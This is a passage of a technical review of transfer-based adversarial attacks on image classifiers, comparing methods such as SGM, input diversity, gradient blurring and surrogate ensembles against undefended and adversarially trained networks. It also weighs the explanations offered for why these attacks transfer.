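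| SGM | 18.9% | 47.2% | 46.5% |
| MUP | 18.5% | 47.6% | 46.6% |
| LinBP | 18.9% | 48.5% | 46.6% |
| IAA | 19.5% | 49.1% | 48.1% |
| DIM | 27.5% | 50.9% | 49.6% |
| BPA | 41.4% | 72.6% | 66.5% |
| LLTA | 45.7% | 75.2% | 68.7% |

In the benchmark, SGM improves on momentum alone by about 13 points on the undefended targets, but it has the second-lowest reported average of the 17 model-related attacks designed for convolutional surrogates. Some of those attacks retrain or fine-tune the surrogate, which takes much more work than changing a gradient. But BPA, like SGM, only changes derivatives in the backward pass, and it beats SGM by 25 points.

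LinBP and SGM have almost the same average success rate, but LinBP does better on VGG-16 (87.7% to 73.2%) and SGM does better on the transformer PiT (33.5% to 22.7%).

The benchmark also reverses the 2020 ranking of SGM and diverse inputs. SGM still does better on VGG-16 and MobileNet-v2, but DIM does better on Inception-v3 and all four transformers. Momentum may explain part of the reversal, because the benchmark adds it to both methods, while Wu and colleagues left it out of their main comparison. When they added it, on DenseNet-201, SGM was clearly ahead of DI on three targets, clearly behind on two and level on VGG19. The surrogate and $\gamma$ could also matter. In Wang, Mo and colleagues' tests on ResNet-50, with the mild decay of $\gamma = 0.6$, SGM with momentum reached 43.65% on Inception-v4, only slightly more than the 42.20% of DI without momentum.

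An attacker can combine SGM with input transformations, although these rankings compare them as alternatives. SGM requires no extra gradient computations, and in tests by Wu and colleagues and by Wang, Mo and colleagues, adding it to diverse inputs improved the attack on every target other than the surrogate itself.

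## Explanations of why these changes improve transfer

If the surrogate were an exact copy of the target, setting $p = 0$ and $\gamma = 1$ would give the attacker the exact gradient of the target's loss. For a very small step, moving each pixel according to the sign of this gradient raises the loss at least as much as any other change within the same per-pixel limit. Any other setting therefore relies on an assumption about how the two models differ. The researchers who proposed these attacks have offered several explanations of why other settings improve transfer, and most of the published results fit more than one.

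### Overfitting to the surrogate

Xie and colleagues proposed random resizing to reduce overfitting, in which iterative attacks tend to exploit quirks found only in the surrogate. If many of these quirks depend on the exact size and position of patterns in the image, a slight resize disrupts them, while weaknesses that networks share are more likely to survive. A perturbation that has to work on many resized copies should therefore rely more on the shared weaknesses.

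Data augmentation usually lowers a network's training score a little and raises its test score. By analogy, an attack that uses input transformations should do slightly worse on the surrogate and better on other models. It clearly does better on other models, but with a single surrogate it's hard to tell whether it does worse on the surrogate, because the success rate there is around 99.9% with or without the transformation.

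That figure can't be used to test the explanation, because a success rate measures only how often the model gives a wrong label. Suppose the ordinary attack raises the surrogate's loss to 20 and the transformed attack raises it to 8. At a loss of 8, the true class has a probability of just 0.03%, so both attacks count as successes, even though the second fits the surrogate much less closely. To test the prediction, researchers would have to report the final loss on the surrogate, or use a white-box task hard enough for the attack to fail sometimes.

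When Xie and colleagues left out Inception-v3 and attacked their other six networks together, random resizing lowered white-box success from 96.6% to 88.9% but raised success on Inception-v3 from 43.7% to 69.9%. The overfitting explanation predicts this pattern.

In the same experiment, however, momentum without resizing reached 71.4% success on Inception-v3 and 96.9% on the six surrogates. It improved transfer slightly more than resizing did without lowering success on the surrogates, so better transfer doesn't require a worse fit. The drop under resizing is also weak evidence for overfitting in particular, since any change that moves the attack away from the surrogates' own gradient can lower white-box success.

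### An ensemble made from one model

A perturbation that fools several networks at once is more likely to fool another one. A network that receives a resized image computes a different function of the original pixels from the same network without the resize. So averaging gradients over many transformed copies might work like attacking many networks. Liu and colleagues call this an implicit ensemble. If $F$ is the surrogate and $T_1, \dots, T_N$ are the transformations, the attacker looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that solves

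$$\max_{\delta} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} J\big(F(T_i(x + \delta)), y\big).$$

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the members of this ensemble all have the same weights. They split the surrogate into its early layers, or front end, and the rest of the network. In this view, the members differ only in how each transformation changes the features that the front end computes. Two transformed copies of an image can look different to a person but produce nearly the same early features, in which case the second adds little.

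Shared weights also limit what averaging can achieve. Treat the part of each member's gradient that other networks don't share as an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the errors of any two members. The average over $N$ members then has an error variance of

$$\sigma^2 \left( \rho + \frac{1 - \rho}{N} \right).$$

If transformed copies of one network have $\rho = 0.6$, twenty copies reduce the variance to $0.62\sigma^2$, and adding more copies cannot bring it below $0.6\sigma^2$. Five separately trained networks with $\rho = 0.2$ would reduce it to $0.36\sigma^2$. These correlations are hypothetical, but a limit of this kind would explain why going from 20 copies to 50 helped the L2T attack so little.

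The results of Xie and colleagues don't clearly support this reasoning, which implies that real networks should improve transfer more than transformed copies of one network. Attacks made on ResNet-152 alone with random resizing fooled Inception-v3 on 53.8% of images, compared with 43.7% for attacks made on six networks without resizing. The ResNet-152 attacks also transferred better to Inception-v4 and Inception-ResNet-v2. The comparison is imperfect because three of the six networks were adversarially trained, which makes them harder to attack in the same number of steps.

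Resizing seems to provide something that extra networks do not. Adding it to the six-network attack raised success on Inception-v3 by 26.2 points, within the range of 21.3 to 33.0 points that it added to attacks on single surrogates. If resized copies were only substitutes for extra networks, the gain should be smaller when the attack already uses six. Resizing may still help because all six networks depend on the exact positions of pixels in similar ways.

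Liu and colleagues also compared the early features of a convolutional network and a vision transformer. The two networks responded to partly overlapping regions, such as object boundaries and high-contrast textures, and some of the changes that a transformation caused in one also appeared in the other. The comparison was mainly visual, and they add that such agreement isn't sufficient for transfer. They designed the FRO attack around this idea. It does well when every attack averages over the same number of copies, but that could be for reasons other than the theory behind it.

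### Flat maxima

The loss can be pictured as a landscape over all possible images. If the target's landscape is a slightly shifted and distorted version of the surrogate's, an image on a narrow peak of the surrogate's loss may miss the corresponding peak on the target. An image in the middle of a broad plateau is more likely to keep a high loss on both. Random transformations could push the attack towards plateaus, because the loss has to stay high while the pixels move. Xie and colleagues similarly suggested that their images remain adversarial across a whole region near the decision boundary, but left testing this to future work.

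Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, describe two ways to measure flatness. Written in terms of the loss $J$, and with $B_\xi(x)$ for the images within a distance $\xi$ of $x$, these are

$$\Psi_0(x) = \max_{x' \in B_\xi(x)} \big( J(x) - J(x') \big), \qquad \Psi_1(x) = \xi \cdot \max_{x' \in B_\xi(x)} \|\nabla J(x')\|_2.$$

Flatness can be measured by the largest drop in loss nearby, or by the steepest slope nearby multiplied by the neighborhood's radius. Small values mean a flat region. Earlier attacks rely on one measure or the other, and Zhang and colleagues argue that such attacks can end in "deceptive flatness", where the loss looks flat around the image but drops sharply close by.

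The problem is how attacks estimate flatness, not how the second measure is defined. If distance is Euclidean and the slope is at most $G$ within radius $\xi$, the loss can drop by at most $\xi G$ there, so $\Psi_0 \le \Psi_1$. The maximum slope over the whole region would therefore reveal any sharp drop, but a real attack samples only a few gradients in a space with hundreds of thousands of dimensions and can easily miss such a drop.

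Zhang and colleagues support the link to transfer with a bound. In terms of the ordinary loss, it is

$$\text{average of } J_{\text{target}} \text{ near } x \;\ge\; J_{\text{surrogate}}(x) - \Psi(x) - D,$$

where $\Psi$ is a weighted average of the two measures and $D$ is the largest difference between the two models' losses near $x$. Suppose the surrogate's loss is 12 and $\Psi$ is 3. If $D$ is 4, the target's average loss is at least 5. If $D$ is 10, the bound falls to −1, which is useless because the loss is never negative. So flatness guarantees transfer only when the two models already agree fairly closely around the image, and that agreement is a large part of what needs explaining.

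The Adversarial Flatness Attack (AFA) transfers well. Images it made on Inception-v3 fooled the vision transformer ViT-B/16 in 56.7% of cases, compared with 50.7% for an attack that penalises steep gradients and 23.7% for one that looks for small differences in loss. Plots for a few examples also show flatter loss around the images AFA produces.

This is much weaker evidence for flatness than it appears. For each sampled point, AFA computes gradients $g_0$ to $g_3$ at four nearby images and combines them as

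$$g_0 + \lambda\big[\beta(g_1 - g_0) + (1 - \beta)(g_3 - g_2)\big] + g_1 + g_2 + g_3.$$

The bracket is the part that promotes flatness. Zhang and colleagues added the last three terms because the combined gradient otherwise changed sign in the later steps, and the attack did much worse without them. With their reported settings, $\lambda$ is about 0.003 and $\beta$ is 0.5, so the bracket changes the weight of each gradient by less than 0.2%, and the update is practically the plain sum of four neighbouring gradients.

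Summing gradients over a neighbourhood favours broad regions of high loss, so the result fits the flat-maximum explanation, but it fits the overfitting and ensemble explanations equally well. AFA also computes 800 gradients per image (four at each of 20 sampled points, over ten steps), and the extra computation may account for part of its lead.

### Low-level features and short paths

Wu and colleagues explain SGM by the low-level information, such as edges and textures, that skip connections carry from early layers towards the output. If different networks share more of this information than of the features their later layers compute, a gradient that comes mostly through skip connections should produce perturbations that transfer better.

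One difficulty is that features and gradients travel in opposite directions. The gradient on the path that skips every residual module is $\partial J / \partial z_L$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's final features, and the skip connections pass it back to the early layers unchanged. It isn't obvious why this gradient should count as low-level information, and Wu and colleagues measured success rates, not which features the perturbation alters in the target.

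Later experiments suggest that the length of the path matters more than the skip connection. Inception-v3 has no skip connections, but each of its blocks contains parallel paths with different numbers of layers. Wang, Mo and colleagues removed the gradient of one path at a time, and the success rate on VGG19 was highest when they removed that of the longest path, which has three convolutions. Their version of SGM for Inception-v3, which multiplies the gradient by $\gamma$ at every convolution, raised PGD's success rate from 29.74% to 45.43% on VGG16, and from 13.76% to 20.77% on ResNet-152.

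The vision transformer ViT-B showed a similar pattern. Its blocks contain a self-attention layer, which mixes information between parts of the image, and a small feed-forward network, each with its own skip connection. Skipping both kinds of module near the model's output improved transfer to VGG19 by 2.32 points, and skipping attention helped more than skipping the feed-forward network. Wang, Mo and colleagues suspect that attention picks up features specific to one model.

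A simpler possible explanation of these results is that a gradient passing through fewer layers depends on fewer of the surrogate's weights, so it may contain less information specific to the surrogate. Skip connections provide the shortest paths where they exist, but the explanation would apply to any network with paths of different lengths. It is similar to the overfitting explanation, except that the attacker limits the backward pass instead of varying the input.

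Wang, Mo and colleagues also mapped the pixels that matter most to DenseNet-121 and found that lowering $\gamma$ from 1 to 0.5 spread the highlighted areas over more of the image. They conclude that SGM moves perturbations from local features to global ones. ResNet-50's confidence in the true class also fell as $\gamma$ decreased. It dropped from 41.35% to less than 0.0001% for one image, while for another it first rose from 19.71% to 21.92% and then fell to 5.50%.

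This evidence covers only four images. The word "global" also fits awkwardly with the original explanation, because edges and textures are local patterns. The two descriptions are compatible if SGM alters simple patterns across the whole image, but checking this would require measuring how the perturbation affects features in other networks.

### Alignment with the data distribution

The most mathematical explanation starts from the observation that networks perform worse on images that don't resemble their training data. A perturbation that makes an image less typical of its class should therefore make errors more likely in every network trained on that data, whatever its architecture.

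Wang, Mo and colleagues quantify this with a measure that Zhu, Sun and Li proposed in 2022, the alignment between the adversarial attack and the intrinsic attack (AAI):

$$\text{AAI} = \mathbb{E}_{x, y} \left\langle \frac{\nabla_x J}{\|\nabla_x J\|_2}, \; -\nabla_x \log p_D(x \mid y) \right\rangle$$

Here $p_D(x \mid y)$ is the probability density of real images of class $y$. The negative gradient of its logarithm, called the "intrinsic attack", points in the direction in which such images become rare fastest. The inner product is large when the attack moves the image in this direction. The definition in the SGM paper omits the minus sign, but the paper's description and proof require it. The true density is unknown, but researchers can estimate the gradient of its logarithm with techniques from generative modelling.

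Proposition 1 in the same paper applies the measure to a very small model, $\hat{y} = x + f(x)$, with two inputs, two outputs and one residual block $f$. The attacker uses the hinge loss, which for class 1 is $\max(0, 1 - \hat{y}_1)$. The proposition requires the first derivatives of $f$ to have a combined size (Frobenius norm) of at most 1, and its second derivatives to satisfy

$$0 \le \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i^2} \le \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i \, \partial x_j}.$$

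It concludes that some $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 gives an AAI at least as high as the ordinary gradient's.

The proof looks at what happens as $\gamma$ shrinks. For class 1, while the hinge loss is above zero, its SGM gradient is

$$-\left(1 + \gamma \frac{\partial f_1}{\partial x_1}, \;\; \gamma \frac{\partial f_1}{\partial x_2}\right).$$

This approaches $(-1, 0)$ as $\gamma$ approaches zero, so the attack moves every image of the class in the same direction. A constant direction has an AAI of zero, because the rises and falls of the density along it cancel over the class. According to the proof, the ordinary gradient's AAI is zero or negative, so a small enough $\gamma$ does at least as well.

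Even if this is right, it has little bearing on SGM on ImageNet. Real surrogates have many blocks and hundreds of thousands of inputs, the attacks normally use cross-entropy loss, and nothing suggests that trained residual modules meet the conditions on the derivatives. The proposition shows only that some $\gamma$ does no worse, not which one. The argument also relies on letting $\gamma$ approach zero, although in practice removing the residual gradient entirely makes attacks less successful. Wang, Mo and colleagues describe it as one type of explanation for a specific setting.

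The proposition also seems to be false as stated. Let $f_1(x) = x_1 x_2$ and $f_2(x) = 0$, and let the images of class 1 form a tight, smooth cluster around the point $(0.9, 0)$. All the conditions hold. Integrating by parts gives, for class 1,

$$\text{AAI} \approx \frac{1.8\,\gamma^2}{(1 + 0.81\,\gamma^2)^{3/2}},$$

and class 2 contributes zero at every $\gamma$. The class 1 value is 0.74 for the ordinary gradient and 0.34 at $\gamma = 0.5$, and it keeps falling as $\gamma$ shrinks, so every $\gamma$ below 1 does worse. The error appears to be in a step that differentiates both components of the gradient with respect to $x_1$, when the second needs the derivative with respect to $x_2$.

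The idea behind the measure could still be right. A direct test would estimate a real surrogate's AAI at several values of $\gamma$ and check whether the AAI rises and falls with the transfer success rate. The experiments after the proposition report success rates instead.

### Why SGM helps a single step on the surrogate itself

Wu and colleagues found that SGM also makes one-step FGSM more successful on the surrogate itself, which helps to distinguish between the explanations. They tested this on their eight surrogates with a perturbation budget of 8, and the benefit was largest for budgets between 4 and 16.

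Only one model is involved here, so $\gamma$ can't be helping by accounting for differences between models. It must help because the exact gradient is unreliable for choosing a large step. Over the range of perturbation budgets where SGM helped most, plain FGSM fooled the surrogates less often as the budget grew.

The earlier example of a residual module with a derivative of −1.5 shows how this can happen. In that example, the ordinary gradient lowers the block's input, while SGM with $\gamma = 0.5$ raises it. Suppose the loss is $J(z) = z + f(z)$, where $f(z) = -1.5z$ for $z$ between −1 and 1 and is constant on either side of that interval, and the attack starts at $z = 0$.

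| Step size | Change in loss with FGSM | Change in loss with SGM |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| 4 | −2.5 | +2.5 |

FGSM is right for any step shorter than 1.5, and SGM is right for any longer step. The skip connection's derivative is 1 everywhere, while the residual module's derivative changes once $z$ leaves the middle range. This fits Wu and colleagues' explanation.

Overfitting can't explain this result, because a single FGSM step already underfits the surrogate and a remedy for overfitting shouldn't improve the fit. The implicit-ensemble explanation doesn't apply either, because it depends on transformed images and SGM doesn't transform images. The flat-maximum explanation concerns where an iterative attack ends up rather than a single step, but the result fits well with the related idea that a smoother approximation of the loss gives a better direction over long distances.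 The low-level explanation works only if gradients for simple features change slowly as the image changes. Alignment with the data distribution also fits, since an image that is unusual for its class should be harder for the surrogate to classify too.

The same one-step tests included the translation-invariant method, which blurs the gradient. The table gives the success rates for images made on ResNet-152.

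| One-step attack | ResNet-152 (surrogate) | VGG19 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 71.53% | 41.96% | 25.66% |
| FGSM with blurred gradient | 49.33% | 49.61% | 33.59% |
| FGSM with SGM | 76.90% | 47.54% | 29.41% |

Blurring improves transfer but makes the attack much less successful on the surrogate, as a remedy for overfitting might, whereas SGM improves both transfer and success on the surrogate. The two methods probably work for different reasons, so a single explanation for every transfer attack is unlikely to be right.

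A better direction for long steps isn't the main reason that SGM transfers, either. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and ResNet-152 as the surrogate, SGM adds 3.8 points to FGSM's success rate on Inception-v3 but 18.3 points to that of ten-step PGD. PGD recomputes the gradient after every small step, so it depends much less on a direction that holds over a long distance. Most of SGM's benefit in iterative attacks must therefore come from a difference between the surrogate and the target. Overfitting, short paths and alignment with the data are all still possible explanations for this part of the benefit.

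## Attacking several models at once, and attacking adversarially trained models

Most of the success rates so far come from attacks on undefended networks. Three adversarially trained networks, which this literature uses as standard targets, are much harder to fool. In tests by Xie and colleagues, the strongest single-surrogate attack, M-DI2-FGSM from ResNet-152, fooled three undefended networks on 74.8% to 78.9% of images, but the adversarially trained ones on only 35.2%, 29.4% and 19.0%. Later attacks have done better, partly by computing gradients on several surrogates at once.

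The word "ensemble" has three meanings in this work. A surrogate ensemble is a set of models that the attacker holds and attacks together. A target can also be an ensemble, if the defender combines the outputs of several models into one answer. Ensemble adversarial training trains a single model on perturbations made on other models.

The three standard targets are single models of this last kind: Inc-v3-ens3, Inc-v3-ens4 and IncRes-v2-ens. Inc-v3-ens3 is one Inception-v3, and the 3 matches the number of models, including itself, that supplied perturbations during its training. The names cause confusion. Wu and colleagues, for example, describe Inc-v3-ens3 as an ensemble of three Inception-v3 networks.

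### Ensemble adversarial training

The method comes from *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017), which identified a flaw in the usual way of doing adversarial training on ImageNet. To save computation, researchers made each training perturbation with one gradient step on the model they were training. A model can then lower its training loss either by becoming robust or by developing a loss surface so sharply curved around each image that a single gradient step points in a poor direction.

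An adversarially trained Inception-v3 had apparently done the latter. With a budget of 16, a single step along its own gradient gave an error rate of 26.6%, not far above its 22.0% error on unaltered images. The same step computed on an undefended Inception-v4 gave 36.3%. When the attacker first moved every pixel by half the budget in a random direction, then stepped along the model's own gradient, the error rate rose to 64.8%.

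Tramèr and colleagues therefore took some of the training perturbations from other networks with fixed weights. For each batch, the procedure randomly picks either the current model or one of the fixed ones, uses it to compute single-step perturbations, and replaces half of the images with perturbed versions. The model being trained can't change the fixed networks' gradients, so it can't lower its loss by making those gradients useless.

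The table shows error rates on unaltered images and the highest error rate across 20 transfer attacks from networks that were not used to generate perturbations for training.

| Model | Fixed models used in training | Unaltered images | Worst transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3, undefended | none | 22.0% | 51.2% |
| Inception-v3, ordinary adversarial training | none | 22.0% | 40.8% |
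| Inc-v3-ens3 | Inception-v3, ResNet-50 | 23.6% | 34.0% |
| Inc-v3-ens4 | Inception-v3, ResNet-50, Inception-ResNet-v2 | 24.2% | 33.4% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, undefended | none | 19.6% | 44.4% |
| IncRes-v2-ens | Inception-v3, Inception-ResNet-v2 | 20.2% | 27.0% |

The strongest transfer attack adds only 6.8 points to the error rate of IncRes-v2-ens. But these models are still vulnerable to an attacker who has their weights. Iterated white-box attacks succeed against them about as often as against the ordinary adversarially trained model.

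The protection against transfer also has limits. Tramèr and colleagues prove a bound on the error under a new transfer attack, but the bound holds only if that attack is not much stronger on average than the ones used in training. Their 20 attacks did not use momentum or random resizing, and the strongest were one-step FGSM attacks. Training with perturbations from one network also does not protect a model against attacks from related networks. Both defended Inception-v3 models were trained with perturbations from ResNet-50, yet ResNet-152 was the best single surrogate against them in the tests of Xie and colleagues.

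### Averaging logits, losses or predictions

An attacker with several surrogates has to combine them into one loss before computing a gradient. Dong and colleagues do this with the logits, the scores that a network gives to the classes before the softmax function turns them into probabilities. If $l_k(x)$ is the list of logits from surrogate $k$, and the weights $w_k$ are non-negative and add up to 1, logit fusion uses

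$$l(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, l_k(x), \qquad J(x, y) = -\log \operatorname{softmax}(l(x))_y.$$

The attacker could instead average the losses or the predicted probabilities:

$$J_{\text{loss}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k J_k(x, y), \qquad J_{\text{pred}} = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, p_k(y \mid x).$$

The choice determines how strongly each surrogate influences the attack. Suppose there are two surrogates with equal weights and only two classes. Surrogate A still classifies the input correctly, with a true-class logit 6 above the other, which gives the true class a probability of 99.8%. Surrogate B already misclassifies it, with a true-class logit 4 below the other. The table shows how fast the combined loss rises as the attack lowers each surrogate's true-class logit relative to the other logit.

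| What the attacker averages | Surrogate A (resists) | Surrogate B (already fooled) |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | 0.134 | 0.134 |
| Losses | 0.0012 | 0.491 |
| Predictions | 0.0024 | 0.017 |

Averaging the losses gives model B about 400 times the weight of model A, so the attack works almost entirely against a model it has already fooled. This happens because cross-entropy loss is almost flat where a model is confident and correct, as A is. Averaging the predictions has a milder form of the same problem. Logit fusion gives the two models equal weight, although a network with larger logits overall still has more influence.

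This may be why logit fusion worked best in Dong and colleagues' comparison, though their own explanation is that logits preserve more detail about each model's output. They attacked three of four undefended networks together and tested the images on the fourth, using FGSM, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM. Logit fusion had the highest success rate on the held-out network in all 12 cases, beating the better of prediction and loss fusion by 1.3 to 9.0 percentage points. With MI-FGSM and Inception-v3 held out, the rates were 87.9% for logits, 83.3% for predictions and 81.9% for losses, compared with 69.8% for the best single surrogate.

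For these logit-fused ensembles, the white-box success rate is measured on the fused network as if it were one classifier. If the true class's logit is 6 above a wrong class's in surrogate A and 8 below it in surrogate B, it is 1 below in the average, so the attack counts as a success even though A still gives the right label. A white-box rate of 97% therefore doesn't mean that the attack fools each surrogate 97% of the time.

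### Six surrogates against a seventh model

In their hold-out tests, Xie and colleagues fused the logits of the six surrogates with equal weights. The table shows the results when each of the three defended networks was held out. The white-box column gives the results for the six surrogates used against Inc-v3-ens3.

| Attack | White-box | Inc-v3-ens3 | Inc-v3-ens4 | IncRes-v2-ens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
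| I-FGSM | 97.0% | 12.9% | 15.1% | 8.8% |
| MI-FGSM | 96.8% | 22.8% | 26.1% | 15.8% |
| DI2-FGSM | 91.7% | 36.3% | 35.0% | 30.4% |
| M-DI2-FGSM | 92.8% | 44.6% | 44.5% | 39.4% |

Attacking the six surrogates together raised the success rate against IncRes-v2-ens to 39.4%, from 19.0% with the best single surrogate. The transformation lowered white-box success by about five percentage points when Inc-v3-ens3 was the target.

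Adding surrogates helped random resizing much more than it helped momentum. Against Inc-v3-ens3, DI2-FGSM's success rate rose from 13.0% with ResNet-152 alone to 36.3% with six surrogates, overtaking MI-FGSM, which rose only from 18.2% to 22.8%. The two attacks did about equally well on undefended hold-out models.

Adding surrogates barely helps a single-step attack against the defended models. In a test by Dong and colleagues, FGSM fooled Inc-v3-ens3 on 15.4% of images when it used six surrogates and on 14.6% when it used only ResNet-152. Tramèr and colleagues likewise found that attacking their three hold-out networks together was no stronger than attacking them one at a time, and their strongest attacks were single-step. Extra surrogates help more against undefended targets. In Dong and colleagues' tests, fusing three surrogates raised FGSM's success on the held-out network by 9 to 12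 points over the best single surrogate.

The hold-out test is also less of a black-box test than it seems, because when Inc-v3-ens3 was the target, the surrogates included the other two models trained with the same method. One of them, Inc-v3-ens4, has the same architecture and was trained on perturbations made on two of the same networks. A real attacker would have to know which defence the target uses and obtain models trained in the same way. Xie and colleagues didn't run the attack without those two surrogates, so it's unclear how much they contributed. Tramèr and colleagues found that Inc-v3-ens3 was not vulnerable to perturbations from Inc-v3-ens4, which suggests that a closely related surrogate is not enough by itself, at least for weaker attacks.

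The best-known result for M-DI2-FGSM, an average success rate of 73.0% against entries from a 2017 competition, has a related problem because three of the six targets were also among the attack's eight surrogates. The attack succeeded on 92.4% to 97.9% of images against those three. Against the other three, which were the leading defences, its success rates were 20.0%, 69.8% and 64.4%, an average of 51.4%.

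Even the 69.8% is not a fully black-box result. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the defence in question randomly resizes and pads images before passing them to IncRes-v2-ens, so the attacker had the underlying network as a surrogate and used the same transformation to build the images. MI-FGSM, which won the competition's attack track, averaged 35.7% against the same three defences, so the transformation helped. The gain was largest, at 24.1 points, against the defence that also resizes and pads.

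### SGM and gradient blurring on the defended models

Wu and colleagues tested SGM on the same three defended networks without using any defended surrogates. They made the images on ResNet-152, on DenseNet-201, or on an ensemble of these two with ResNet-34. They also tested translation invariance (TI), which blurs the gradient. The budget was 16 and the attacks ran for 20 steps. These are the success rates against Inc-v3-ens3:

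| Attack | ResNet-152 | DenseNet-201 | Three surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 12.47% | 18.16% | 37.63% |
| Momentum | 24.20% | 31.79% | 54.68% |
| DI | 28.48% | 34.84% | 65.29% |
| SGM | 31.57% | 41.45% | 66.08% |
| TI | 45.36% | 42.76% | 75.04% |
| TI with SGM | 52.62% | 46.11% | 87.65% |

Using three surrogates raises every attack's success rate by at least 19 points over the better of the two single surrogates, and raises that of TI with SGM by 35 points. With three surrogates, TI with SGM succeeded on 85.11% of images against Inc-v3-ens4 and 77.75% against IncRes-v2-ens. Attackers can evidently fool these models most of the time without a defended surrogate, or even an Inception network.

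With three surrogates, SGM alone beats DI only slightly against Inc-v3-ens3, but by nearly five points against the other two defended models. It helps more when added to TI, which it improves with every choice of surrogate.

Wu and colleagues remark that ResNet-152 is a better surrogate than DenseNet-201 against defended models, although DenseNet-201 is better against undefended ones. In their results, ResNet-152 is better against defended models only for the two attacks that use TI. For the other four, DenseNet-201 is still better, by six to ten points against Inc-v3-ens3.

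### Why blurring works better here

TI's lead is surprising because it does poorly on undefended networks. With ResNet-152 as the source model, it fooled the undefended Inception-v3 on 37.97% of images, compared with 53.95% for DI and 57.22% for SGM. With DenseNet-201 as the source, it did worse than plain PGD against VGG19 and ResNet-152. TI fooled the defended Inception-v3 more often than the undefended one, though attacks on the defended models ran for 20 steps instead of 10.

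Wu and colleagues note that TI was designed for attacking robustly trained models. It was meant to produce a perturbation less closely tied to the parts of the image that the surrogate relies on. This would help if an adversarially trained network relies on different parts of the image from an ordinary one, since a sharply placed perturbation would miss those parts, while a blurred one would cover more of the area around each feature.

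Another possible reason is how the defended models were trained. Their training perturbations came from unblurred gradients, which can change sign from one pixel to the next. The models may have learned to ignore fine noise in particular, leaving them more vulnerable to smoother patterns. An ordinary network has no such resistance, so blurring the gradient mostly loses useful detail. The success rates fit both explanations. One test would be to repeat the training with blurred perturbations and see whether TI loses its lead.

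### The same attack in different papers

The 44.6% of Xie and colleagues and the 87.65% of Wu and colleagues both come from surrogate ensembles attacking Inc-v3-ens3, but they are not comparable. The papers use different budgets, surrogates and images. The effect is easiest to see where three papers ran nearly the same attacks from a ResNet-152 against Inc-v3-ens3:

| Attack | Xie and colleagues | Dong and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
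|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM or PGD | 5.4% | 9.3% | 12.5% |
| Momentum | 18.2% | 22.1% | 24.2% |
| DI | 13.0% | not tested | 28.5% |

DI's success rate is more than twice as high in the last column as in the first. The ranking also changes, with momentum ahead of DI in the tests by Xie and colleagues but behind it in those by Wu and colleagues.

Several differences in setup would raise the success rates that Wu and colleagues report. They allowed a slightly larger budget and more steps. Unlike the other two papers, theirs also kept images that the target might misclassify without any attack, which could account for some of the 12.5% for PGD.

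Results for the same attack also vary between papers when the surrogate is an ensemble. Dong and colleagues and Xie and colleagues both attacked six networks with Inc-v3-ens3 held out, using the same seven architectures and training methods. Dong and colleagues reported a 37.6% success rate for MI-FGSM with a budget of 16 and 20 steps, while Xie and colleagues reported 22.8% with a budget of 15 and 18 steps. The gap of about 15 points from such choices is larger than many of the improvements that papers report for new attacks.

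### A decay factor for each surrogate

In an ensemble, SGM needs a separate decay factor $\gamma$ for each surrogate, since ResNets need stronger decay (around 0.2) than DenseNets (around 0.5). Wu and colleagues found that the best value depends mainly on the surrogate and hardly at all on the target, so the attacker can choose it without access to the target by testing adversarial images crafted on one surrogate against another. For their ensemble, they tuned $\gamma$ for the two ResNets against DenseNet-201, and for DenseNet-201 against ResNet-152.

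In the extended SGM paper, Wang, Mo and colleagues used a single $\gamma$ of 0.8 for an ensemble of ResNet-50, DenseNet-201 and Inception-v3, and SGM still improved transfer. Against SENet-154, it raised the success rate of PGD from 52.28% to 67.95%, and that of SIA, the input transformation that alters each part of the image separately, from 91.89% to 94.91%. Against the vision transformer ConViT-B, it raised SIA's success rate from 22.37% to 32.62%.

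A value of 0.8 is milder than the best value for any of the three surrogates alone, since Inception-v3 works best at about 0.6. Using a separate value for each surrogate might therefore have worked better, but the two papers differ in too many other ways to tell.

Choosing each $\gamma$ separately may unbalance the surrogates' contributions, because SGM changes the size of a surrogate's gradient as well as its direction, and the attack adds the gradients before taking the sign. In an idealised network of 16 blocks with $f' = 1$ in each, the blocks multiply the ordinary gradient by $2^{16} = 65{,}536$, but by only $1.2^{16} \approx 18$ at $\gamma = 0.2$. The gradient won't shrink as much in real networks, but a surrogate with strong decay could still lose much of its influence on the combined gradient. The attacker could prevent this by rescaling each surrogate's gradient before adding them.

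### Newer ways to combine surrogates

The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues compares eight ensemble attacks. It lists four convolutional networks as surrogates (ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3), and the undefended targets outside the ensemble are four transformers. The table gives each attack's success rate on ViT, its mean over the four transformers (calculated from the individual figures) and the benchmark's printed average, which also includes the surrogates and five defences.

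| Attack | ViT | Mean of four transformers | Printed average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ensemble | 32.2% | 54.4% | 66.8% |
| Ghost | 18.2% | 24.7% | 43.9% |
| LGV | 28.0% | 44.6% | 58.8% |
| CWA | 23.9% | 39.7% | 59.7% |
| SMER | 33.0% | 55.3% | 65.3% |
| SVRE | 31.5% | 54.2% | 66.2% |
| AdaEA | 32.1% | 54.1% | 67.1% |
| MBA | 53.7% | 71.0% | 74.1% |

Wang and colleagues' table doesn't support their conclusion that attacks which adapt the surrogates' weights or regularise their gradients outperform plain averaging. Of the four attacks they cite, only AdaEA, which adapts the weights and reduces conflicts between gradients, has a higher printed average than the plain ensemble, by 0.3 points. The other three have lower averages. SVRE adjusts the average gradient using the differences between models, CWA searches for flat regions where the surrogates' optima lie close together, and SMER learns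 the weights by reinforcement learning. On the transformers, only SMER beats the plain ensemble, by less than a point.

MBA is the exception, with a lead of more than 16 points on the transformers. It fine-tunes a surrogate once to estimate a probability distribution over its weights, then attacks many networks sampled from that distribution. This gives it more models to attack without training each one from scratch. LGV also collects several networks, by training a surrogate further at a high learning rate, but it does worse than the plain ensemble.

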